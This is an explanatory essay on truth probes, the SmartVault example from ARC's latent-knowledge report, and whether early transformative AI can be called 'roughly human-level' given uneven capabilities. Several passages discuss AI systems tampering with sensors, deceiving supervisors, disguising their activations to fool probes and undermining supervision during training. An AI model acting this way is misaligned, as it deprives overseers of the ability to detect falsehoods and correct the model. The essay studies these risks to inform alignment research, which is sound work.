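# Uneven AI abilities and the assumption that early transformative AI will be roughly human-level

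## What are truth probes, and why does it matter whether early AI is roughly human-level?

A truth probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that uses a neural network's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text) to estimate whether a statement is true or whether the model is lying. These are different questions, and researchers have built probes for each. Both kinds are meant to detect latent knowledge, which is the information a model's internal state contains about a question, whether or not it shows in the output.

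Probes make mistakes, but some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, think this will matter less than one might fear. They expect the first transformative AI systems, meaning the first to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to be roughly human-level. They think imperfect probes would be good enough for such systems, which could then help develop better methods for their more capable successors. But AI systems are far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so it is unclear what calling them "roughly human-level" implies about their abilities, or about how badly a probe might fail on them.

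### The tampered camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The SmartVault is an imaginary building, full of sensors and actuators, that guards a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI system does. The system is built around a predictor, which takes in what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted video rates best.

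Some sequences of actions leave the diamond safe on its pedestal. Others leave a convincing fake there or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video looks just as good. Yet the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to forecast correctly what the camera will show once it no longer shows the room. That information is inside the model but missing from the predicted video, which is all that people look at. More cameras would help for a while, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not treat them as a satisfactory solution. Sufficiently sophisticated plans may get round any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is in a bad position anyway.

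The obvious remedy is to question the predictor by adding a second output, called a reporter, that shares its internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter is trained on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and a person can tell exactly what happened. The hope is that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly.

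Training a reporter on human-labelled cases may not make it truthful, because two very different reporters fit the easy cases equally well. The "direct translator" takes what the predictor's internal state registers about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" takes the predicted video and works out what a person who watched it would conclude. Write t(x) for the true answer in situation x and m(x) for the answer a person would give. The training labels are always m(x), since people supply them. If people are right about every training case, then m(x) = t(x) on all of them, both reporters score perfectly, and more data of the same kind cannot separate them. If people are sometimes wrong, the human simulator reproduces their mistakes and gets the better score. The two reporters differ only when a person would be wrong, as with the perfect fake, where the translator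 answers no and the simulator answers yes, and these are the cases a reporter is needed for.

Christiano and colleagues tried several fixes. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result, since she knows what she did. This rules out a reporter that copies a casual observer, but not one that makes the best possible inference in human terms, which would still miss an attack that exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. Giving people AI assistants to widen their understanding would help catch more attacks, but not necessarily all of them, because training may give the predictor knowledge that assisted human science would need far more resources to reach. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline and philosophical cases, so these problems arise even for mundane questions whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who could see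 what had happened.

### Building a linear probe

A linear probe is about the simplest reporter one could attach to a model. To build one, a researcher starts with statements whose truth is known, say "Paris is the capital of France" (label y = 1) and "Rome is the capital of France" (y = 0), and usually has hundreds or thousands of them. She feeds each statement to the model and records the activations at one chosen layer and position, often the last piece of text in the statement. Each statement thereby becomes a list of numbers, h, which in a large language model has several thousand entries. She then looks for a list of weights w, of the same length, and a single number b, such that

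p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1, so that one can treat p as a probability. Fitting means choosing the w and b that minimise the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

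over the labelled statements. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights, since several thousand weights can fit a few hundred statements perfectly by accident. The language model itself does not change at any point. To judge a new statement, the researcher records its h, computes p, and counts the statement as true if p exceeds a threshold.

The vector w is a direction in the space of activations. The probe works to the extent that true and false statements fall on opposite sides of a flat boundary perpendicular to w, which isn't guaranteed. A probe for lying is built the same way, except that y records whether the model was lying when it produced the text, for instance because someone had instructed it to deceive.

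It is even possible to do the fitting without labels. Collin Burns and three colleagues showed this in 2022 with a method they called Contrast-Consistent Search. They paired each statement with its negation, let the probe assign probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ to the two, and minimised

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, which keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. It takes a further bit of information to settle which end of the scale means "true". Across the datasets tested, the method beat asking the model directly by about four percentage points on average.

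A linear probe is far too small to be a human simulator itself, so it can only track what people would say if the network already computes something similar. A language model that has learned to predict human writing probably does, because this would help it predict. Its activations may then contain a "what a human would say" feature as well as whatever tracks the truth. When the probe is trained on statements that people judge correctly, w can point along either one or somewhere between them, and a high score on more statements of the same sort will not show which.

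### How good does a method have to be?

ARC chose the most demanding standard available, the worst-case standard, which requires a method to work for every way a model could plausibly turn out and not only for the models someone has tested. Its researchers played a game between a "builder", who proposes a way of training an honest reporter, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which the proposal would fail. One plausible counterexample is enough to reject the proposal, however unlikely the situation. But the failure must be blatant, meaning that the model understands the question and has the information to give a better answer, yet its answer is plainly wrong.

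Christiano and colleagues wanted a worst-case solution because they feared that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, too fast for anyone to find a replacement, and that warning signs would come late or not at all. They also thought worst-case research might be easier in one respect, because testing an idea on paper takes far less time than running an experiment. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

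In 2022, Burns tried to solve much the same problem but was content to study it empirically rather than in the worst case. He suspected that incidental regularities of trained networks, such as their tendency to represent useful features as simple directions, would be very helpful and possibly necessary. He would count a method as successful if it was basically fine to act as though its answers were true. He did not think good results on current models were enough, and he thought much empirical alignment work was unlikely to scale. He said plainly that his own results did not show that anyone could distinguish a model's beliefs from what a human would say, and he sketched a separate proposal for superhuman models.

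Suppose a probe sorts 98 per cent of new statements correctly in ten different models. By Burns's standard, that is progress and a reason to try an eleventh. ARC's breaker would still object, because the ten results do not rule out an eleventh model whose internal concepts do not match human ones. Existing probes can meet an empirical standard but not the worst-case one. Anyone who wants to rely on them for transformative AI therefore needs a reason to think that the first such systems will have internal concepts that match human ones.

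### The bootstrapping argument

The bootstrapping argument supplies that reason. Its proponents mostly state it in passing; spelled out, it goes like this.

1. The first transformative AI systems will be *roughly human-level*.
2. Because they are *roughly human-level*, the checkers (the people, with their tools, who judge whether a model's statements are true) can still get most answers right, and so can label data for a probe and notice when it fails.
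3. Because they are *roughly human-level*, these systems are not skilled enough to hide from a probe what their internal states register.
4. Because they are *roughly human-level*, the falsehoods that slip past an imperfect probe do damage that people can survive and repair.
5. These systems are still good enough at research to develop better methods before much stronger systems arrive.
6. So imperfect probes suffice for the first generation, and later generations will have better methods.

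The first premise uses the phrase explicitly, and the next four rely on it. Premises 2 to 4 require that the systems not be too capable, while premise 5 requires that they be capable enough to do original research. If ability were a single quantity, a system near human level could meet both requirements, and I suspect that is much of the phrase's appeal.

Christiano and colleagues described this argument in 2021, when they introduced the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. One of the two hopes they found among people who were optimistic about alignment was that the problem would eventually arise for superintelligent systems, but weaker systems could help solve it first. They preferred not to depend on that hope, and noted that the AI helpers might have "uneven capabilities" and would need close oversight.

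Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, developed the idea further. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagined a company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year and has six months to two years to prepare before a less careful rival does the same. He thought Magma could use its first systems, among other things, to research how to make even more powerful ones safe. In a later essay, *Success without dignity*, he called such systems "human-level-ish" and divided the task into first getting to safe systems of that kind and then keeping control as AI goes beyond them. He thought it equally plausible that the first part would be easy or extremely hard. He named a descendant of Burns's method and whatever came out of ARC's work among the methods that might be enough for that part.

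OpenAI, a leading AI company, then adopted the plan. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" that could then work on that problem. It planned to validate its models partly by reading their internal states, using an automated search for "problematic internals". According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the AI companies' best guess at the time was a plan of this broad type, in which developers extend human supervision step by step and try to make it work.

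One reason to expect the first transformative systems to be no more than human-level is that large numbers of them could make up for their limited ability. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could take over the world*, an interview with Karnofsky, suggests that machines with human-level intelligence could be enormously influential if the world's computers could run tens or hundreds of billions of them. This makes premise 1 possible but doesn't show that it is likely. It also creates a problem for premise 4, because billions of copies of one system would usually make the same mistake.

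### What the premise has to secure

OpenAI started from the premise that current training depends on people's ability to supervise a model, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than they are. Karnofsky's corresponding goal for Magma was to keep supervision "competitive" with the AI, so that the systems rarely or never succeed in deceiving their supervisors. Truth probes also depend on people's ability to judge answers, because people need correct labels to fit a probe and some cases with known answers to find out whether it still works.

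If developers reward a model whenever a probe reports honesty, they may train it to make its activations look honest. Karnofsky therefore saw more promise in reserving such tools for testing, because a model that has never been penalized for its internal states has not been trained to disguise them, and only an extraordinarily capable system could anticipate the test and prepare for it. In *Success without dignity*, he suggested that even training on internal states might be enough to get developers started, because manipulating those states may be too hard for roughly human-level systems. His reason, given in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, was that altering one's own "digital brain" seems a good deal harder than ordinary deceptive behaviour, which is an intuition rather than a measurement. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its methods also assumed models could not detect and undermine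 supervision during training, and that this assumption might fail.

The consequences of error also matter. Karnofsky expected every safeguard to be leaky in practice, and compared this to a bed net with holes, which still gives some protection and does not mean that anyone will catch malaria. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much time people have to notice a failure and respond. He thought there might be only months between human-level-ish systems and far more capable ones, though with many AI researchers at work even months could be enough. He put the chance that AI would quickly become very powerful relative to its supervisors, before any safe human-level-ish systems existed to help, at below 50 per cent. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* also warns that methods that had worked on human-like systems could later fail without any visible sign, with a model going from being honest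 to only appearing honest.

All three arguments treat "human-level" as something a system either is or is not. Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, questioned this soon after OpenAI's announcement. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, his interview with one of the new team's two leaders, he observed that most AI systems are not exactly human-level at anything. GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time, knew more facts than any person could but was worse at arithmetic than a person with pen and paper. Leike did not dispute the unevenness, but said the important comparison is between the skills a system would need to deceive people and those it needs to help them. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also treats skills separately. It sets a target "capability profile", a level for each of many skills, and allows for handing over some tasks while people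 keep control of others.

The GPT-4 examples date from 2023, but the objection does not depend on them. Premise 2 is about how much a model knows in each subject compared with the people checking it. Premise 3 is about its skill at concealment, premise 4 about its speed, number of copies and access, and premise 5 about its skill at research. One system could know far more virology than anyone who checks its answers and still be very bad at disguising its activations. Another could be mediocre at research but excellent at lying. Both might be "roughly human-level" on average, but the bootstrapping argument would fail at a different step for each.

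## What can "roughly human-level" mean for a system with uneven abilities?

Researchers call a system with such uneven abilities "jagged". The word comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), an experiment that gave some of 758 consultants access to GPT-4. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, credits the word to Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the study, and some of its popularity to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. On a product-development exercise, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25 per cent faster, and graders rated their work about 32 per cent higher, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The other exercise was a brand-strategy case whose answer depended on clues in interview notes. On that one, 84.5 per cent of those without AI got the answer right, against 70.6 per cent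 of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those who had also had a short lesson in prompting it. Both exercises resembled the consultants' daily work, and they were given no indication of which one GPT-4 would get wrong.

People's abilities are uneven too, so *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind proposal by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), calls a model jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern. Using people as the reference is a convention. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* imagines a bat scientist who finds humans remarkably good at seeing and terrible at sonar.

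### One profile, four readings

Imagine a system with five skills, each compared with a large sample of adults. The unit is the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. If x is the system's score, μ the average person's and σ the standard deviation, then

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Suppose "roughly human-level" means within one standard deviation of the average adult, or between −1 and +1. If people's scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall in that range, about 98 per cent score below +2, and about one in 740 reaches +3. The invented system scores +3 on recall of facts, +2 on coding and mathematics, −1 on visual puzzles and −2 on long-term memory.

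The system qualifies on average, since the mean of its five scores is 0.8. But only one skill, visual puzzles, is within the human range, and it is right at the edge. The mean is also little help to the checkers in predicting what they will face. When they grade a factual claim, they are checking a system whose recall is at +3, and when the system has to keep track of a project for months, it relies on a memory at −2.

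The system's floor, its weakest skill, is well below human level. Most people would also fail if judged by their weakest skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another DeepMind framework, divides cognition into ten faculties and describes a system that beats the median adult on all ten. If the ten were independent, only one person in 1,024 would manage that. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would. The floor also depends on how finely the skills are divided. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system can do well on some tasks and fail at others that look similar, so a coding score of +2 may conceal a type of program that the system nearly always gets wrong. Splitting coding into fifty smaller skills would reveal that weakness and lower the floor without any change in the system.

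The system's best skill passed human level long ago. One could instead reserve "roughly human-level" for a system whose best skill is only at human level. If we lower every score by the same amount until recall, the highest, is at human level (0), coding and mathematics fall to −1, visual puzzles to −4 and long-term memory to −5. Such a system would be easy to check but not much help with research.

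The remaining reading covers only the skills that a particular job needs. Fixing a short program takes coding, mathematics and recall, and the system's lowest score among these is +2. Running a six-month research project also takes long-term memory, where the system scores −2. The forecasting group AI Impacts (2014) noted that people sometimes use "human-level" this way, for instance about the ability to do AI research, and OpenAI's "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" is most naturally read this way too. This reading fits the bootstrapping argument's premise about research, but it doesn't specify how strong the system is in abilities the job doesn't require.

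Whether a system is human-level at a job also depends on who does the parts it is bad at. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) models a job as a series of tasks and its output as the product of their success rates. If a system succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each of nine tasks but 30 per cent of the time on a tenth, it completes the job about 27 per cent of the time. If a person who succeeds 95 per cent of the time takes over the tenth task, the figure rises to about 87 per cent. The gain is much smaller for jobs that people cannot divide up so neatly.

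The average, the floor and the peak are all special cases of one formula, the generalised mean,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n]^(1/p),

where the s are positive scores and p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score, and as p rises towards infinity it approaches the highest. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied it to published scores for GPT-5, on a scale where 100 per cent stands for a well-educated adult. The ordinary average was 58 per cent, but averaging M(p) over values of p from −1 to 1 gave 24 per cent.

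The lower figure depends heavily on how a zero score is handled. GPT-5 scored zero on storing long-term memories, and at p = 0, M(p) is the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Fourati replaced the zero with one millionth and got 16 per cent. Replacing it with one per cent would have given about 40 per cent.

### Human-level at everything

AI Impacts argued that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify may look "very super-human". We can test this with the invented profile. The middle column below raises every skill by two standard deviations, just enough to bring long-term memory up to the human average. The last column shows the result if developers improve only the weak skills.

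| | Starting profile | Every skill up by 2 | Only weak skills repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | +3 | +5 | +3 |
| Coding | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Mathematics | +2 | +4 | +2 |
| Visual puzzles | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Long-term memory | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation of the five scores | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.20 |

If every skill improves at the same rate, the gaps between skills stay the same, and recall reaches +5 by the time the system's weakest skill reaches human level. About one person in 3.5 million would score that high if the bell curve held that far out. Now suppose recall gains r standard deviations for each one that memory gains. Recall starts at +3 and memory has to gain 2, so recall stands at 3 + 2r when the system qualifies. That is +7 if r = 2 and still +3 if r = 0. For recall to be as low as +1, r would have to be −1, meaning that the system's recall got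 worse as its memory improved.

So the claim has a weak form that is hard to dispute and a strong form that depends on r. In the weak form, a system that is already far above people at something will still be above them when its last weakness disappears, unless it loses that strength. In the strong form, it will be even further above them than it is now, which is true only if its strong skills keep improving while the weak ones catch up. AI Impacts' *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* states the assumption that skills develop independently and at different rates, and gives arithmetic as an example of a skill that would be far past human level by then. But the skills don't have to be independent, since gaps also persist if all skills improve at the same rate. The claim would fail for a system whose skills all rose to human level at about the same time, but in 2023 GPT-4 could already recall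 more facts than any person.

The size of the excess is less meaningful than it looks. *General capability* points out that classical intelligence tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve, so the steps between scores are equal only by convention. Nobody has shown that going from −2 to 0 is the same improvement as going from +3 to +5, and at +5 there are hardly any people to compare a system with. But the order of the scores doesn't depend on equal steps, so the system's recall would still be better than almost anyone's when its memory became average.

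This makes the floor a poor warning sign. Someone who doesn't treat a system as more than human-level until it matches people at everything will have waited while recall rose from +3 to +5. Coey makes this point about worst-case evaluation in general, which sounds cautious but gives late warning when abilities are very uneven. For the bootstrapping argument, "human-level at the floor" is the wrong thing to hope for. Such a system would be good enough at research, but it would also have the superhuman strengths that the rest of the argument depends on it lacking.

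### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues proposed a way to put a number on unevenness. They compute z for each task and clip it, so that nothing counts as more than C standard deviations above or below the human average:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, (x − μ)/σ)), with C = 3, for example.

The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores,

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ],

where N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores. A system that is equally far above people at every task has J = 0, and so does one that is equally far below them. The invented profile has J = 1.94, and so does its mirror image, with a dreadful recall and an excellent memory. J therefore cannot replace the profile for anyone who wants to know which abilities to worry about, which is one of the uses Morris and colleagues have in mind for their profiles.

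Their worked example compares two Google models on two tests. One is AIME 2025, a fifteen-question mathematics competition for American school students who did well in an earlier round. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

| | Human average | Standard deviation used | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z | Gemini 3 Pro | z |
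|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| J | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two scores. J fell from 1.50 to 0.91, and Morris and colleagues take this as a sign, in their simplified example, that Gemini is becoming smoother. They use the numbers to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two tests. Even as an illustration, the example has several problems.

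Both tests have a maximum score. A perfect score on AIME (15 out of 15) gives z = 2.50 and a perfect score on ARC gives z = 1.57, so a model that got everything right would have J = 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already within two questions of the maximum on AIME and had far more room to improve on the ARC puzzles. If the next model was better at both, the gap between the two scores was almost certain to narrow, however much the model's mathematical ability had improved beyond what AIME can measure.

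The human averages also come from different groups. The AIME average comes from selected mathematics students, while the ARC average comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a study that paid online crowd workers to attempt the puzzles and allowed them three tries at each. Compared with ordinary adults, most of whom could do very little of AIME, both models would probably reach the ceiling of +3 in mathematics. That would make J about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The number of tries also matters. Crowd workers solved 47.8 per cent of the harder puzzle set on their first attempt, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points. Measured against that average, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41 per cent gives −0.29 instead of −1.02.

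More basically, the standard deviation for ARC measures variation between puzzles, not people. LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each of 400 puzzles, and the standard deviation of those rates is 22.8 points. Morris and colleagues take −1.02 to mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro is in roughly the bottom 16 per cent of people, but that doesn't follow from variation between puzzles. Each participant saw only about five puzzles, and 16.7 per cent of participants solved none of theirs, while 33.8 per cent solved every one they tried. A score of 41 per cent therefore beats more than a sixth of participants, though some of the spread in their scores is luck because each saw so few puzzles.

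Clipping makes J misleading when a system's strengths exceed the ceiling. If every skill in the invented profile rises by 2, the scores become +5, +4, +4, +1 and 0. Clipping at 3 turns these into +3, +3, +3, +1 and 0, and J falls from 1.94 to 1.26 even though the gaps between the skills have not narrowed. Someone tracking J would wrongly conclude that the system was becoming more like a person. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of human performance, which would give it a clearer meaning but not remove the effect. Burnell and colleagues' percentiles have the same limitation, because a system cannot outperform more than 100 per cent of a sample.

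### Breadth, speed and depth

A system that scores +5 on recall might know more subjects than any one person, work faster, or know things that nobody can judge. People's ability to check what it says differs greatly between these cases, so the score alone does not show whether they can.

An advantage in breadth causes the least trouble for people checking a model's answers. A model might answer questions about viral proteins, Norwegian inheritance law and Byzantine coins. A virologist, a lawyer and a historian could each check one answer, though nobody could check all three. The main obstacle is the expense of finding the right specialists. Questions that straddle two fields are harder to check, because the specialists have to understand each other well enough to judge the answer together.

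A model whose advantage is speed and volume might write in an hour what a department writes in a year. No one could read all of it, even if a competent reader could understand every page. Checkers can instead examine a random sample. If they check 300 statements and find none false, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one per cent of the batch are false. Sampling works well for detecting common mistakes, but it is nearly useless for finding a handful of falsehoods in a million statements, and even one may matter if it concerns something important.

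Depth is different because no available person could judge even a single answer, however long they took. The SmartVault attack that relied on an unknown fact about transistors was an example. But people can sometimes check an answer they could not have found. There may be a proof that no mathematician would have discovered but that any good one can follow line by line. Coey cites proofs, and drugs with a desired effect, as results that are easy to verify once someone has them. A system can be far better than people at producing such results while people can still check them.

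Only depth makes correct labels impossible to get, even with enough money and patience. This weakens the conclusion about a system that is human-level at everything. If its +5 in recall is mostly breadth, a large team could still label its factual statements and train a probe on them. Its +4 in mathematics would be more worrying wherever it made claims without proofs. Standard deviations measure only how rare a score is among people, so they don't show whether other people could check the answers.

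### Which human?

So far the comparison has been with an average adult, but researchers disagree about whom to compare systems with. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), the source of the GPT-5 scores, uses a "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Morris and colleagues allow either the general population or experts. Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on this choice, and on whether it must match humans at every skill. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard because it requires them to match humans across the whole range of abilities.

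On MMLU, a hard quiz covering many subjects, non-specialists score 35 per cent and experts about 90 per cent in their own fields, according to the newsletter One Useful Thing. A model that scored 80 per cent in every subject would do far better than an ordinary person but worse than each expert in their own field. It would probably beat any one of those experts on the whole quiz, since a virologist is a layperson in law, but it would lose to a committee with one expert per subject.

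The same shift affects the invented profile. Suppose the average professional programmer is at +2.5 on the adult scale for coding, and programmers vary half as much as adults in general. The system's +2 then becomes (2 − 2.5)/0.5 = −1 on the programmers' scale. The system is better at coding than 98 per cent of adults but worse than 84 per cent of programmers.

The comparison also depends on tools and cost. Morris and colleagues compare the bare model with unaided people. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools, although they admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. AI Impacts distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it at a human price. Ability at any price is enough when asking whether a system might seize resources or cause destruction. Human-level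 cost matters for hopes of running billions of copies, because a system that cost a thousand times a researcher's salary would be too expensive to run in the numbers needed to make up for its weaker abilities.

In the bootstrapping argument, the right benchmark depends on the premise. For labelling statements, it is the best team of checkers a developer can assemble, equipped with libraries, laboratories and other software. Such a team may keep up with a system that no individual could. For research, the benchmark is the professional alignment researcher. For hiding information from a probe, there is no human benchmark, because people do not rearrange their neurons to deceive a classifier. Without a human average and standard deviation, z cannot be calculated. Only testing the system against the probe could show how good it is at hiding information.

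## How uneven are today's AI systems compared with people?

Most other skills do have a human benchmark, and researchers have begun to put people and models on the same scales. But people and models find different tests hard. Three volunteers got nearly every question right on VPCT, a test of simple visual physics. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions, people who had or were working towards PhDs in other subjects scored 22 per cent, slightly worse than guessing. Many models do worse than people on the visual test but better on the science questions, and no single scale of ability can represent both results.

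### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026, researchers at an AI policy lab published a statistical model with four scales. They started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI, a research organisation, computes for each AI model from its results on many benchmarks. In their version, each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a guessing floor g (0.25 if there are four options) and four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability. The expected score is

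g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in a linear probe. When the weighted abilities add up to exactly d, σ gives 0.5 and the expected score is halfway between guessing and perfection, which is 62.5 per cent on a four-option test. Actual scores scatter around the expected one, more on some benchmarks than on others.

Because the formula adds abilities together, a strength can make up for a weakness. Suppose a benchmark draws on two abilities, each with a weight of 1, and has a difficulty of 1 and no guessing. A model with abilities of 3 and −1 and a person with abilities of 1 and 1 both total 2, so the formula predicts a score of 73 per cent for each. If the benchmark instead required both abilities at once, with a difficulty of 0.5 for each, multiplying the two separate curves would give 17 per cent for the model and 39 per cent for the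 person. The researchers tried a version like this, but the fit did not converge. The version they kept may therefore overrate uneven systems on work that needs several abilities together.

The calculation includes people as nine extra test-takers: the average human, the skilled generalist, the domain expert, a committee of each of those three, the top performer, and two tiers of high-school competitors. The researchers fitted the model without choosing the four skills beforehand, then named each skill after the benchmarks that depended on it most.

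| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in late August 2026 | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every human tier | Already past |
| Agentic work (long tasks rather than questions) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles ("fluid intelligence") | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average human, near the skilled generalist, below experts | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
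| Older question-answering tests | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but nobody has run the tests that define this axis on current models | None |

AI models have a large lead over people in science. On WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, PhDs in the relevant field scored 43.3 per cent in chemistry and 60.5 per cent in biology, while the best models reached 80.9 and 87.5 per cent. But every model on this axis since 2023 scores above the human tiers, and the researchers conclude that the tests mostly reward recall across a whole field rather than the ability to do research. Much of this lead is therefore breadth, which is the easiest kind of advantage for checkers to cope with.

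On GPQA Diamond, PhDs answering questions in their own field got 81.2 per cent right, and the best model got 94.6 per cent. If a developer asked one such expert to label these questions for a probe, nearly one label in five would be wrong, about three and a half times the model's error rate. A panel of experts with more time would presumably do better.

### How solid are the human scores?

Only 6 per cent of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. Adding two assumptions made the runs agree. One is that the human tiers keep the same order on every skill, so skilled generalists never rank above domain experts, and no individual ranks above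 a committee of similar people. The other is that each release in a family of models is likely to improve on the one before, although the data can override this. With both assumptions, the model also predicted scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index did.

The experts' lead over models on the puzzle axis depends on the rule that experts cannot be worse than generalists, plus whatever the other benchmarks contribute. The researchers' list of human scores includes average people and science graduates on the ARC puzzles, but no domain expert or top performer on any of the three tests that define the axis. The evidence for the agentic axis is weaker still, since none of the three tests that define it has any human score.

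Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently, on average 2.7 units lower on the agentic scale and 0.7 higher on the puzzle scale. By that placement, models are about to pass every human tier at agentic work but are still worse than the average person at puzzles. Both placements fit the scores equally well, so the data cannot show which is correct.

The projected dates deserve little trust. The researchers estimated how fast the record on each axis had risen over a year and a half and extended that trend. Using the four runs that differ from the rest shifts the dates by anything from a few months to years, and the 95 per cent intervals are several years wider than the table suggests. The date for agentic work is the least certain. The evidence for unevenness is much stronger. In all ten runs, models are better than people at science but no better than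 skilled generalists at puzzles, and the contrast is larger in those four runs.

### Memory and self-knowledge

AI benchmarks mostly cover what developers want models to do, and they can miss abilities that people take for granted. *A Definition of AGI* instead scores AI systems on ten domains of human ability, each worth ten points. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results.

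| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled between the two models, but the scores did not become more even. The standard deviation of the ten domain scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1 because GPT-5 reached full marks in two domains and still scored zero in another. Retrieval scores are low partly because that domain penalizes made-up facts. Both models are old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current systems.

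The marks stop at the level of a well-educated adult so, like clipped scores, they don't show strengths above that level. GPT-5's mark of ten in mathematics covers arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, and a model that could also prove new theorems would get the same mark.

AI models also score lower on tests of self-knowledge than one might expect. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Twelve engineers, twelve PhD students and twelve high-school students took a shorter version with 153 questions. The best model scored 66.8 overall, almost the same as the engineers' average of 66.7, so it was roughly human-level by that measure. The median model scored 57.9. Even the weakest human group outscored the median model by 18 per cent on metacognition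 and by 51 per cent on self-awareness, which includes knowing which questions one can answer.

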